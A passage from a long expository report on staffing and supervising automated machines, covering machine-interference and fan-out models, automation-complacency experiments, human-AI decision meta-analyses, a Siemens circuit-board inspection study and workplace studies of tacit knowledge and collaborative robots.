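| 10 | 84% | 70% | 8.4 | 7 minutes |
| 12 | 80% | 80% | 9.6 | 10 minutes |
| 13 | 78% | 85% | 10.1 | 12 minutes |
| 18 | 65% | 97% | 11.7 | 27 minutes |

If machines never had to wait for the operator, each would run 92% of the time, regardless of how many there were. With 13 machines, the number fan-out allows, each runs only 78% of the time, yet the operator is still idle 15% of the time. The operator can't use idle time from a quiet period to restart machines that later stop together.

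In the model, each additional machine adds some output, but less than the one before, so there is no sharp limit like 13. One operator can never keep more than 12 machines running on average. Going from 13 machines to 18 adds the output of about one and a half machines. That might still pay if the machines are cheap and the operator's time is expensive, so the right number depends on prices as well as on the machines.

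According to *Machine-repairmen problem*, these results do not change if machines stop at more regular intervals, as long as the averages stay the same. They do depend on how much repair times vary. Nine repairs of 1 minute and one of 41 minutes also average 5 minutes, but if one operator has twelve machines, about half of the other eleven will have stopped by the end of the long repair.

Sharing repairers between machines reduces the time broken machines wait for repair. The notes give an example with 60 machines and 10 repairers, where each machine makes one part a day while running, breaks down every 2 days on average and takes half a day to repair. If each repairer has six machines of their own, the factory makes 35.3 parts a day. If all ten look after all 60 machines together, it makes 39.7, about 12% more. As with the composite coal face, this gain comes only from how the work is organised,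 although the example ignores the time repairers would spend walking and assumes that each of them can repair every machine.

### How much fan-out overstates

Crandall and his co-authors described fan-out as an upper bound. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) tried to estimate how far below that bound people fall. They added each machine's waiting time to the interaction time in the formula. If a stopped machine goes unnoticed for 5 minutes on average, the fan-out in the example drops from 13 to 60/(5 + 5) + 1, or 7.

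Twelve people, most of them with military or pilot training, each supervised four simulated drones with one of four kinds of decision support. A drone waited 35 seconds on average when the operator was busy with another one, but 264 seconds when the operator had not noticed that it needed attention. Accounting for these waits reduced the predicted number of drones one person could supervise by between 36% and 67%. The reduction was smallest with the most automated support, in which the software armed and fired weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

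With only three people per version, the percentages are rough. The formula also arguably counts some time twice, because a drone in the queue waits while the operator helps another drone, and the formula has already counted that help. But queues caused much less of the waiting than missed problems did. In a factory, jidoka should make missed problems rarer, but it does not shorten queues.

Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which people's performance worsened markedly once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In the table above, one operator reaches that level with 10 machines. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) recommends planning for repair robots to be busy 60–70% of the time, because faults come in bursts, the robots themselves break down, first attempts fail, and some complex repairs take very long. A factory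 that replaced its repairer with a robot would still need spare repair capacity, because broken machines would still queue for repair.

Calculations from averages are still common. *FleetScape* (2026), on an interface for supervising drones, says researchers use fan-out to estimate how many drones one person can control. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how much help a single robot needed while learning four tasks, and estimated that one operator supervising ten such robots would be busy between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. Applying the fan-out formula to these figures would give roughly 33 to 118 robots per person. The paper does not draw this conclusion, and warns that its averages set no upper limit on how many robots request help at once or how long they wait.

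### What the basic models leave out

Both models treat stops as independent events, so in the machine-interference model all twelve machines are down together for only about one minute in 65 days. But a power cut or a faulty software update can stop them all at once, as has happened with robotaxis. If one person then spends 5 minutes helping each machine, the last one waits 55 minutes. A staffing plan that works for ordinary stops may therefore be useless when all the machines stop together.

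The models also assume that the average length of an intervention stays the same however many machines there are. Olsen and Goodrich expected interventions to take longer as the number grows, because the operator has to find the machine that most needs help and then work out what has happened to it. They thought this second task was probably the main limit on fan-out, whatever the robots could do. If each additional machine added 15 seconds to every intervention, the fan-out in the example would fall from 13 to 9. Some more recent methods do not allow for this either. The review *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026) notes that Fleet-DAgger, which directs a supervisor to the robots that most need help, assumes that people can switch between robots immediately.

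The model also omits fatigue, since its operator works as fast in the eighth hour as in the first. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) tested people who helped automated vehicles remotely and found that they could handle several requests in parallel, within limits. These limits depended less on the operators than on how long a vehicle could wait and how many missed requests were acceptable. The participants were alert and rested, so the result may not hold at the end of a night shift.

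One person may also be unable to do all the work that the formulas assign to the operator. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) cites the argument that nobody can help one vehicle and watch the whole fleet at the same time, and gives the two tasks to different people. A single figure for vehicles per person does not show this division. Some repairs also need a particular skill or someone on site. If all the stopped machines need an electrician, extra line workers will not shorten the queue. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) gives the example of a cable on the floor, which a remote operator cannot move. Its method assigns each failure to a person based on their abilities, past results and current workload.

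### Models that add the missing work

Several recent models relax these assumptions. *Dynamic Repair and Maintenance of Heterogeneous Machines Dispersed on a Network* (2026) models a repairer who travels between different kinds of machines in different places. Travel times are random, and the repairer can interrupt a repair or a journey when something more urgent comes up.

Siwek and Świetlicka (2026), in *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots*, simulated a hospital in which the porters who carry goods also load the robots, receive their deliveries, help clean them and rescue them when they fail. Robots and porters shared the lifts. The simulation used 33,079 real transport requests from a hospital in Freiburg, but the staffing, deadlines and mix of goods were assumptions.

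Adding two robots made the service slightly worse. The share of requests that were late or incomplete rose by 0.37 percentage points, and by 0.82 points for urgent requests. For every 100 beds, supporting the robots took 56 minutes a day, and the porters' idle time in stretches of at least 10 minutes fell by 11.5 minutes.

In a later version of the simulation, which added travel time to each pickup, the robots brought no stable benefit. In one scenario without robots, doubling the assumed lift capacity cut late requests from 55% to 3%. These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions, so they are weak evidence about any real hospital. But the simulation does show how a robot can complete its deliveries without saving labour, which a model of the robot alone could not reveal.

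The order in which a person helps machines also matters. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, modelled several software agents that share one person, who is only sometimes available and answers one question at a time. While an agent waits, it can continue with other parts of its task. It can also search old records for the answer and withdraw the question if the search succeeds.

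Researchers have proved that no rule that scores each agent separately always gives the best order, because the cost of answering one question first depends on which others are waiting. Their rule estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks each, its average cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of three standard rules for deciding when to ask. One person can therefore support more work if the requests arrive in a better order, but the model assumes that the person's answers are always correct.

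### Leaving the machines alone

These models set no limit on how far better machines can reduce the work. If the machines in the example ran for 600 minutes between stops instead of 60, the fan-out would be 121, and an operator with twelve of them would be busy only 10% of the time. As in Toyota's example of the remaining tenth of a job, the reduced workload saves wages only if the operator has other work nearby.

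If nobody is nearby when a machine stops, its repair time includes the wait until someone arrives. For example, a machine might be left alone for an 8-hour night, with the same random stops as before.

| Average running time between stops | Share of time running with help at once | Share of an unattended 8-hour night running |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 12% |
| 10 hours | 99% | 69% |
| 100 hours | 99.9% | 96% |

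A machine that stops every hour is good enough for many purposes if an operator is beside it, and making it a hundred times more reliable increases the share of time it runs by only 8 percentage points. Overnight, the same improvement determines whether running it unattended is worthwhile. A machine that quickly clears its own jams gains as much as one that never jams. If twelve machines each run for an average of 100 hours between stops, the morning shift would usually find about one of them stopped.

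## Experiments on people supervising automation

The staffing formulas assume that the operator notices every stopped machine and responds correctly. Researchers can test that assumption by having people supervise an automated system, controlling its faults, and counting how many faults people catch. Much of this work has used students and computer simulations, but a few experiments took place in working factories and warehouses.

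### Checking a machine that usually works

Automation complacency is the tendency of people to check a machine less well once they have come to expect it to work. The classic evidence for it comes from *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). In the study, 40 people ran a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They did a steering task and managed the fuel by hand while the computer monitored the system for faults. The computer missed some faults, and the participants had to catch those themselves.

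*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, an earlier report from the same group (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes an experiment with 24 adults aged 19 to 43. Sixteen times in every 10 minutes, the pointer on one of four meters drifted off centre. If the computer detected this, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within 4 seconds. If it didn't, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had 10 seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. The researchers warned participants that the automation was not completely reliable, but told them to focus on steering and fuel.

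For one group, the computer's detection rate stayed constant. In each 10-minute block, it caught 14 of the 16 faults for half of these people and 9 of the 16 for the other half. For the other group, the rate switched between those two levels every 10 minutes. The computer therefore missed an average of 4.5 faults per block in both groups, which differed only in whether its detection rate changed.

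The groups did not differ significantly in the first block. In each of the next eleven blocks, the people with the changing computer caught significantly more of the faults it missed. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while that of the group with the steady computer stayed low. The report's test statistics make chance an unlikely explanation, but they don't measure how many more faults people would catch in a factory.

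Among people who worked with a steady computer, those whose computer missed 7 faults in 10 minutes were not significantly more alert than those whose computer missed 2. This does not fit well with the common idea that people relax because a machine is excellent, since the worse computer missed nearly half of all faults. Steady performance seems to have been enough to make people relax. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the people who had worked with a steady computer improved, but they still did not reach the level of the others.

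The 1993 paper also reports that when monitoring was the only task, people detected the faults very efficiently, however reliable the computer was. Complacency in these experiments was therefore a problem of divided attention, which makes it more relevant to a machinist who looks after six lathes than to an inspector at a single screen. The result doesn't refute Bainbridge's point about watching processes where little happens, because the display had 16 faults every 10 minutes.

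The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. The review also concludes that automation bias, in which people follow a decision aid's wrong advice or overlook what it fails to flag, affects teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. A factory could slip known bad parts into the flow to see whether anyone removes them, but it would not make a machine less steady just to keep its operators alert.

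A machine can also become less reliable without visible change, as when dust gathers on a camera lens. Tan et al. call this "silent reliability degradation". Operators have to infer the decline from a few scattered errors while doing their own work.

### Recovery after the automation fails

After noticing a failure, a person still has to take over. The 1992 report includes a separate experiment on this, in which 24 young adults repeatedly worked for 10 minutes by hand, 10 minutes with one task automated, and 10 minutes by hand again. Automating one task generally helped people with the others, and returning to manual control caused no lasting drop in performance. This result is mildly encouraging, but ten minutes is far too short for a skill to fade.

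Participants' attention lapsed before their skills declined. The researchers built small irregularities into the automated task and asked participants to report them afterwards. They had noticed 50% of the irregularities in automated steering, 40% in automated monitoring and only 25% in automated fuel management.

A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment, it ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by people's scores, then calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of +1 means that scores always rose as automation increased, −1 that they always fell, and 0 that the two were unrelated.

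| Measure | Experiments with data | Average rank correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation was associated with better routine performance and worse recovery from automation failures. The correlation with workload narrowly missed statistical significance, and individual experiments gave conflicting results. Recovery worsened most when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. On a welding robot, that is the difference between software that shows an operator the current is drifting and software that corrects it. The correlation for recovery across this boundary was −0.90, but it appears to be based on only two experiments.

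These correlations show the direction of an effect but not its size. An experiment that compared two conditions and found a significant difference scored +1 or −1, however large the difference was. All but four of the experiments used students. None gave people practice with automation failures beforehand, so the meta-analysis cannot show whether such practice would help.

Li, Wickens and colleagues studied a task closer to production work. Their participants controlled a simulated robotic arm in routine and abnormal scenarios, with automation that supported different stages of the task. The 18 experiments included what seems to be the same one, which showed the full pattern of better routine performance, lower workload and poorer awareness as automation increased.

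Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict performance in complex work settings. They argue that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in essentially unpredictable ways. If they are right, the 18 experiments don't show how well an experienced control-room crew would recover. The objection is weaker for one operator at one press, which is a fairly simple system.

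### When checking makes the result worse

Some advocates of automation go further and argue that human intervention in a reliable system is redundant at best, and can do harm by adding delays and errors. For decisions with two possible answers, such as accepting or rejecting a part, a short calculation shows when this is true. Let p be the share of decisions the machine gets right, c the share of its wrong decisions that a checker overturns, and e the share of its right decisions that the checker overturns by mistake. Checking reduces the number of errors only if

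(1 − p) × c > p × e

Suppose a machine is right 95% of the time and the person checking it catches 80% of its errors. In 1,000 decisions, the checker corrects 40 of the 50 errors. If the checker also overturns more than 4.2% of the 950 correct decisions, they add more errors than they remove. That limit falls to 0.8% when the machine is right 99% of the time, and to 0.08% at 99.9%. As the machine improves, a checker whose own accuracy stays the same can therefore start to do more harm than good.

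This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If missing a defect costs a hundred times as much as throwing away a good part, a checker who catches defects the machine missed can be worth having even if they also overturn many correct decisions. The calculation also leaves out cases the machine can't decide.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed each difference in performance as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. A value of 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

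On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = +0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). But where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = +0.46), while adding a person lowered performance where the AI was better (g = −0.54).

The split appears in one of the underlying studies, in which researchers gave people the same kind of AI help with three tasks. In the two tasks below, the AI was right 73% of the time.

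| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, the people best able to supervise a machine are those who could do its job better, and they become harder to find as machines improve. Bainbridge made the same point about computers that decide better than their operators.

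In more than 95% of the combinations, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision, much as a factory inspector uses a camera system. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Those combinations slightly outperformed whichever of the two did better alone (+0.22), but with so few results this could be chance.

The meta-analysis covers only tasks that both the person and the AI could do alone. If a robot cannot remove a torn wrapper, no experiment can compare its performance with a worker's, so the meta-analysis would not include that case. The negative average is therefore evidence against having people check decisions that a machine already makes well, but not against having them handle the exceptions.

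Experiments with newer, generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) show the same pattern. For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers, collecting 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35).

The second figure is based on only 171 results, because most of the experiments never tested the AI alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process, and warn that the agents may have missed or misread studies. They also included only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the AI models were probably out of date by the time of the analysis. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work, but this finding comes from comparing different experiments,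 so it does not prove that the division of labour was the cause.

### Inspecting circuit boards at Siemens

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) tested how workers check an AI's assessments in a real production task. At a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, 48 workers, who averaged almost 14 years' experience, each inspected images of 200 printed circuit boards, 28 of which were defective. They had 35 minutes and could consult a reference image of a faultless board and the AI's quality score for each board, where a score below 90 suggested a defect. The researchers told the workers that the AI could make mistakes, but not how often.

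The researchers randomly assigned some workers to see only the score. The others also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking where on the board the AI had found something unusual. Both groups saw identical scores, so any difference between them came from the heatmaps.

The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of two shares: good boards that a worker approved and defective boards that the worker rejected.

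| Measure | AI alone | Workers with score only | Workers with score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 95.6% | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Defective boards rejected | 92.9% | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Right AI verdicts that workers overruled | – | 6.5% | 1.4% |
| Wrong AI verdicts that workers overruled | – | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Misjudged boards out of 200, calculated from these rates | 5 | about 13 | about 3 |

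The heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.2 points. Workers took about 5 seconds per board with or without them, so the gain did not come from working more slowly.

The workers who saw only the score caught, on average, more than four of the AI's five errors, but they also overruled 6.5% of its correct verdicts on the other 195 boards, creating almost 13 new errors. The factory would have done better on this task by letting the AI decide alone. Workers who saw heatmaps corrected nearly all five errors and created fewer than three, so they did slightly better than the AI.

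Most of that improvement came from good boards. The AI wrongly rejected three, while workers with heatmaps wrongly rejected fewer than one on average. The workers missed about two defective boards, the same number as the AI, so a manufacturer worried mainly about defects reaching customers would gain little from having these workers check the boards, even with heatmaps. The workers took about 16 minutes per 200 boards to prevent roughly two mistakes. Checking only the 29 boards the AI rejected would take them about two and a half minutes and might prevent most of the same mistakes, but the experiment did not test this.

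The experiment had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the score alone helped or hindered people. It took place in 2021, with an AI built for these four types of board. The defect rate, 14%, was also higher than workers would normally see. People have more reason to keep looking when they find a defect every minute or so than when they find one a day.

The researchers excluded another eight workers from the analysis, six because they ran out of time and two because they approved every board. Including them did not change the conclusion, but factories do have to plan for inspectors who approve everything.

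A parallel experiment with 113 radiologists casts doubt on heatmaps as a general remedy. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.1% to 83.8% with heatmaps, compared with 82.2% for the AI alone. But radiologists with heatmaps overruled only 50.8% of the AI's wrong verdicts, compared with 57.7% without them. The heatmaps mainly led radiologists to agree with the AI more often, which helped because it was usually right. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant average effect of explanations, while the 2026 one found that explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. An explanation probably helps most when a person can check it at a glance, as a worker can check whether a marked component is missing.

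### Overriding an algorithm's instructions

Warehouse workers often receive instructions from software and can choose not to follow them. This kind of oversight differs from monitoring a robot, but it raises the same question of whether the person's decision improves the result.

*Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studied packers at the warehouses of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. An algorithm chose the box for each order and the sequence for packing it. Workers departed from its instructions for 5.8% of packages, which on the whole made packing slower.

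The researchers distinguish two reasons for these departures. Sometimes the worker had information that the algorithm didn't use. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022), summarizing this research, explains that the algorithm ignored whether items could be folded or squeezed, so packers could fit some orders into smaller boxes than it had recommended. In other cases the instruction was too complicated to follow exactly, or the worker didn't want to follow it. Taking a larger box saves the effort of arranging the items tightly.

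Sun and colleagues still let workers override the packing instructions, but they trained a model to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. They then randomly assigned orders to the old or the new algorithm. Among the packages the model had picked out, the new algorithm reduced the share that workers moved to a larger box from 29.5% to 23.8% and cut average packing time by 4.5%.

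This is joint optimisation on a small scale, because an algorithm that gives slightly worse instructions on paper can do better in practice if people will carry them out. Packers in both groups were free to override the instructions, so the result doesn't show whether that freedom was worth keeping. According to the Olin Blog, from Washington University in St. Louis's business school, the researchers wanted AI to support human judgement and discretion rather than operate autonomously, but the experiment didn't test that approach.

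Experiments in retail have compared different amounts of discretion. The decisions resemble production planning, since somebody has to set a quantity from an uncertain forecast. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* describes a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha at a retailer of replacement car parts, where merchants could override the software's demand forecasts. The overrides helped in some circumstances, but their average effect was negative.

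*The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a seminar abstract from the Bauer Human-Centered AI Lab, summarises a field experiment on automatic stock ordering. Store managers kept postponing orders that the algorithm recommended and rushed to place orders when it recommended none. A manager who knows about a street festival next week has a good reason to depart from the recommendation, but one who always waits a few more days probably doesn't.

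A factory could therefore gain by allowing overrides only where workers have information the software lacks, such as that a pallet is damaged or a machine is running hot. It could also feed that information to the software. Each addition would give people less reason to intervene, as advocates of full automation expect.

### What experiments can and cannot settle

The main strength of these experiments is random assignment. The Siemens workers did not choose whether to use heatmaps, so the heatmaps, rather than differences in skill, explain why the workers who had them did better. Observing a factory can rarely establish a cause this clearly.

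Finding out whether a machine needs a human supervisor requires comparing its results with and without one, not just measuring how well the person supervises. In the complacency experiments, the computer missed faults by design, so somebody had to catch them, but people who were busy with other tasks often failed to. At Siemens, the workers who saw only the score caught most of the AI's errors and still made the result worse. Poor supervision is a reason to remove the supervisor only if the machine does better alone. Even a good supervisor is needed only if the machine does worse alone and no cheaper safeguard would be enough.

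Failures in these experiments are also far too frequent. The fault-detection experiment had 96 an hour, whereas each crew in the earlier plant example faces one manual take-over every 10 years. At that rate, researchers would need about 1,000 crew-years to see 100 take-overs. They can create failures in a simulator instead, but people who know they are in an experiment may expect something to go wrong.

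A session of an hour or two cannot show how experience changes the results, or how skills fade over years. The Siemens workers had long experience of inspecting these products but not of supervising this AI. After a year with the heatmaps, they might have learned which marks to ignore, or they might have stopped looking at the boards and just followed the colours.

The experiments don't cover staffing or maintenance. No participant had to walk to a machine, wait for an electrician or decide which of three stopped lines mattered most, and somebody else kept the computers running. At Siemens, the comparison with the AI alone covers 200 judgements about images, but not the work people would do to clean the camera, retrain the software for a new board and find out why so many boards were defective.

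## What researchers saw and heard in automated workplaces

A machine's log records when the machine stopped and for how long, but not that a worker heard an odd noise and tightened a bolt an hour earlier. The worker's job description may mention only loading parts. Researchers have looked for this kind of work by watching shifts and asking people what they do. These methods can uncover tasks that nobody thought to count, which an experiment with a fixed task can't do. But researchers can rarely tell how much those tasks matter, because factories seldom run the same line without the tasks for comparison.

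### From the plant floor to the screen

Operators of an old paper machine at Frogmore Mill in England told a visitor that they used to listen to the vacuum box and the boiler, watch the tension of the paper and touch it to judge how moist it was. When the process drifted, they adjusted the machine by hand. Computer control moved much of this work to a screen.

Shoshana Zuboff of Harvard Business School spent several years studying that change for her 1988 book *In the Age of the Smart Machine*. A Christian Science Monitor review from the same year, *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, lists three paper mills, a pharmaceutical company, a bank, an insurance company and a telecommunications company among the sites she studied.

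*I wouldn't bank on IT*, a critical review of the book, describes a "crisis of trust" among workers at the pulp mills. They were unsure what the symbols on their screens stood for, or what they had done by pressing a button. Some operators used closed-circuit television to watch the floors they had once walked, and they built up mental pictures of the plant. One engineer said that anyone who saw a dash on the screen had to connect it with a room 25 feet square and 24 feet high, full of pulp.

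Zuboff's wider argument, as Burton-Jones reconstructs it in *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?*, is that computers both automate work and record data about it that people can learn from. She called the second effect "informating". Operators who once knew the process by feeling and smelling the pulp now need to reason from patterns in the data. Those who learn to do so may understand the process better than their managers. Managers who feel threatened by this may automate more and restrict what workers can learn, or use the data to monitor them. At one mill, production workers could at first see the same cost and price information as managers, and they used it to make profitable changes.

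This complicates the three explanations given earlier for why people remain beside machines: inability, cost and answerability. If managers take decisions away from operators to protect their own authority, a plant may give operators little to do even though it would run better with more of their help. Low human involvement is then poor evidence that the machine can work without people.

The book's fame is weak evidence that its findings have held up. Burton-Jones examined 186 articles in leading information-systems journals that cited it, and his coders judged that 153 of them cited it only in passing. Zuboff also observed a period of transition, when people who had learned the work by hand had to adapt to screens. Their distrust may have passed as they learned, but their successors would never have had the older knowledge, which was the loss that worried Bainbridge.

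One process plant rotated its operators every three weeks among two fully automated reactor systems, two partly automated ones and others run by hand. This could preserve their experience of both manual and automated operation, but the plant intended to automate all the systems before long, which would have ended the manual practice.

### Hearing and feeling a fault

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people can use but cannot fully put into words. Böhle, Milkau and Rose looked for it among skilled workers at conventional and computer-controlled machine tools in German mechanical engineering (*Computerized manufacturing and sensory perception*, 1992). The workers judged by sound whether a machine was running smoothly, although one of them said that what they heard could not be "precisely described and measured". Another mounted workpieces by touch and used a gauge only to confirm what the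 hand had felt. The workers said that even identical machines have their own peculiarities, so each worker had to get to know a particular machine.

Fritz Böhle and his co-authors distinguish two ways of working. In "objectifying" action, a person collects information, thinks about it and then acts. In "subjectifying" action, perceiving, feeling and acting happen together. For example, a machinist makes a cut, senses how the metal responds and adjusts the next cut accordingly. The researchers argue that neither way of working can replace the other, because materials vary in ways that nobody can measure individually.

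German researchers have also applied this idea to the process industries. Böhle and colleagues mention reports that workers who monitor highly automated plants have a "sixth sense" for what the instruments are about to show, or will fail to show. Their own detailed evidence comes from machine tools, where the worker stands next to the cut. On a conventional machine, the worker also feels the cut through the handle. Computer control takes away much of that contact, but Böhle and Milkau reported in *Computerised Manufacturing and Empirical Knowledge* that a feeling for machines and materials remained important for work on computer-controlled machines.

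These are mostly workers' own accounts of their skill, and a machinist who remembers correct warnings but forgets false alarms would overstate that skill without meaning to. To measure how well a machinist can hear a worn tool, researchers would have to record the machinist's judgement before anyone inspected the tool, then count both correct warnings and false alarms.

Even if the skill is as good as the workers believe, machines may still learn it. A programmer can do little to write rules for a skill that nobody can describe, but some systems learn from examples instead. They need recordings of machines and a record of what went wrong afterwards. This data is easy to collect for tools that wear out every day but hard to collect for a fault that occurs once in ten years, so tacit knowledge probably protects work on rare faults from automation better than work on common ones.

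### Faults that never reach the log

In *The ‘Future of Employment’ on the Shop Floor*, Pfeiffer argues that shop-floor workers handle more change and complexity than people often assume. Forecasts of job losses usually class assembly as routine, but Pfeiffer argues that this is the wrong test of whether these workers' jobs can be automated.

Her 2016 study of assembly work gives the detail behind this view. It draws on 62 interviews at five German companies, mostly with assembly workers and lasting 45 to 90 minutes each, as well as 13 group discussions and 14 workplace observations. Four of the companies supplied the car industry, and the fifth was a small maker of specialised machinery.

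One worker described the switches that detect parts on a conveyor. When one stuck, the machine reported a fault, but the switch was sometimes so well hidden that it took a long time to find. The worker then loosened it with a spanner and moved it back a millimetre, because fetching an electrician would have taken far too long. Another worker adjusted a robot arm as soon as it put down one part badly, because each collision knocked the arm further out of place and one jam would lead to more. In both cases the machine's log might record a brief stop, but not who ended it or how many further stops that person had prevented.

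Experienced workers also became suspicious when a measurement stayed the same for too long, and they had quick ways of checking whether it was real. That partly answers Bainbridge's question of who notices a faulty alarm, at least where someone is still near the machine. Software could also flag a reading that doesn't change, although someone would have to set the time limit for each sensor.

In 2015, the body shop of a German carmaker had as many workers as industrial robots. Its workforce had fallen by 32% between 2001 and 2014, while automation had increased by 25%. A worker in charge of eight welding and handling robots stepped in 20 to 30 times per shift to prevent faults. In an 8-hour shift, that is once every 16 to 24 minutes, or once per robot every two to three hours. A staffing estimate based only on recorded stops would leave out all of this work.

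The study treats these interventions as indispensable. That is plausible for a highly automated shop where a small fault can stop a whole process, but no count shows how many interventions prevented a stop. Finding out would require workers to skip some of them at random, which managers would have good reason to refuse. The workforce shrank by almost a third, which also supports the opposing view, since a plant can need fewer and fewer people even while people remain essential to it.

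Some of the interviews fit what advocates of full automation expect, which is that workers' experience is no longer needed once it has been used to solve a problem. One machine had 40 outlet valves, and a tiny crack in any of them spoiled its vacuum. Workers kept notes on the problem but could not reliably tell which valve was at fault. They persuaded their supervisor to have a mechanic replace all 40 every six months, so a routine Saturday job replaced a difficult diagnosis. Another worker pointed out that when the company dismantled machines and sent them to other sites, the workers' improvements went with them.

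Workers at one supplier also described a change that resembles the pooled repairers in the machine-interference model. The company had been moving from giving each worker five machines to having five workers share 20, with whoever was closest going to the next one. One worker called this the most productive arrangement but said it put people under much more pressure. Another said that walking from press to press worked only in theory, because some presses ran for four minutes and others for eight. That worker stayed responsible for one press and helped colleagues until it opened. The model predicts the gain in output but does not account for the strain on workers or the ways they adapt the plan.

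Planning software added to the extra work caused by robots and presses. It sometimes listed parts as available when they were not at the workstation or in the storage location, so assemblers had to search for them or change the order of work.

The interviewers looked for situations in which experience played a prominent part and found some in every area of assembly. This method can reveal experience that managers had overlooked, but it cannot measure what share of the work depends on it. The interviews and observations took place between 2006 and about 2008, although the study described them as still typical of German assembly in 2016. The interviews alone cannot establish the study's conclusion that robots cannot replace these human abilities, because they describe what people do and did not test any robot.

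### Before, during and after a robot arrives

*Boundary Crossings* (2019) describes three car-industry firms near Detroit that introduced collaborative robots, or cobots, which limit their force so that people can work close to them. The researchers interviewed owners, managers, engineers and production workers, and gave the firms invented names.

| Firm | Before | During installation | Afterwards |
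|---|---|---|---|
| Uno Motors, a large unionised carmaker | People inspected engines by eye | Specialists tried out several small uses, wary of friction with the workforce | Robots with cameras inspect engines and wiring; workers repair the faults they find; skilled workers maintain and control the robots |
| Duo, a parts maker with fewer than 100 employees | No robots, because conventional ones were expensive and outside firms would have controlled the programming | An engineer with no robotics experience learned to program them | 12 robots; production and maintenance staff program them, and technicians analyse quality problems |
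| Trio, a maker of vehicle badges with 200–500 employees | About 10% of moulding machines stood idle for lack of workers | An engineer and two newly hired technicians designed and built the robot stations | More than 20 robots; operators supply packaging and remove finished goods, supervisors clear simple errors and technicians deal with the rest |

The firms reported large gains. A specialist at Uno said that failed electrical connections, the carmaker's worst warranty problem, had not occurred for three months. At Duo, output on large jobs rose from about 1,600 parts a day to 3,400, partly because the robots allowed an unattended third shift. If Duo had previously run two equally productive shifts, the third would account for 800 of the additional parts and faster production for the other 1,000.

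At Trio, the largest gain came when people redesigned the process. Flaws in the plastic badges became visible only after chrome plating, when it was too late to repair them. The engineer and technicians had a robot warm the mould between parts, which cut scrap from about 10% to less than 2%. People also continued to monitor the machines. A team leader said one robot worked so fast that she had to keep an eye on it.

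One of the researchers worked for a distributor of the robots they recommend, and the three firms are all successes. *Boundary Crossings* mentions another large manufacturer whose attempt failed because its unionised workers did not trust its plans for the robots, but does not examine that case. Studying this failure might have revealed more about what successful installation requires.

A supervisor at Trio said that nobody had lost a job to a robot. This is credible, because the plant was so short of workers that it bused in temporary staff from 50 miles away. But a count of lost jobs may leave out temporary workers the plant no longer needs. The cases also do not give hours of labour before and after automation, which would show whether total human work fell.

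Ang, Sankaran and colleagues (2024), in *Embracing Levin's Legacy*, followed the development of Quendabot, an Australian construction robot that drives screws into timber buildings. Its developers wanted to relieve workers of repetitive and strenuous work. They ran out of time to complete the automatic screw feed, so a person on site had to hand the robot its screws, a leftover task of the kind Bainbridge described.

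If something blocked the robot, it stopped until someone solved the problem. On a production line this would resemble jidoka, but it worried the lead project engineer on a building site, where a delay in one job holds up others. The prototype does not yet show how much work would remain for people once the robot was in regular use.

The developers agreed that future users should take part from the start, but one project engineer thought that the people who built and programmed the robot had kept close control of the project and could have involved the physical trades more. Ang and colleagues attribute this partly to Australian carpenters often being independent contractors, who are harder to keep involved. They interviewed engineers, developers and a timber consultant who had once been a carpenter and spoke for the users. He predicted less fatigue and no lost jobs from a change that would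 mainly affect other people.

### Which work shrank, grew or moved

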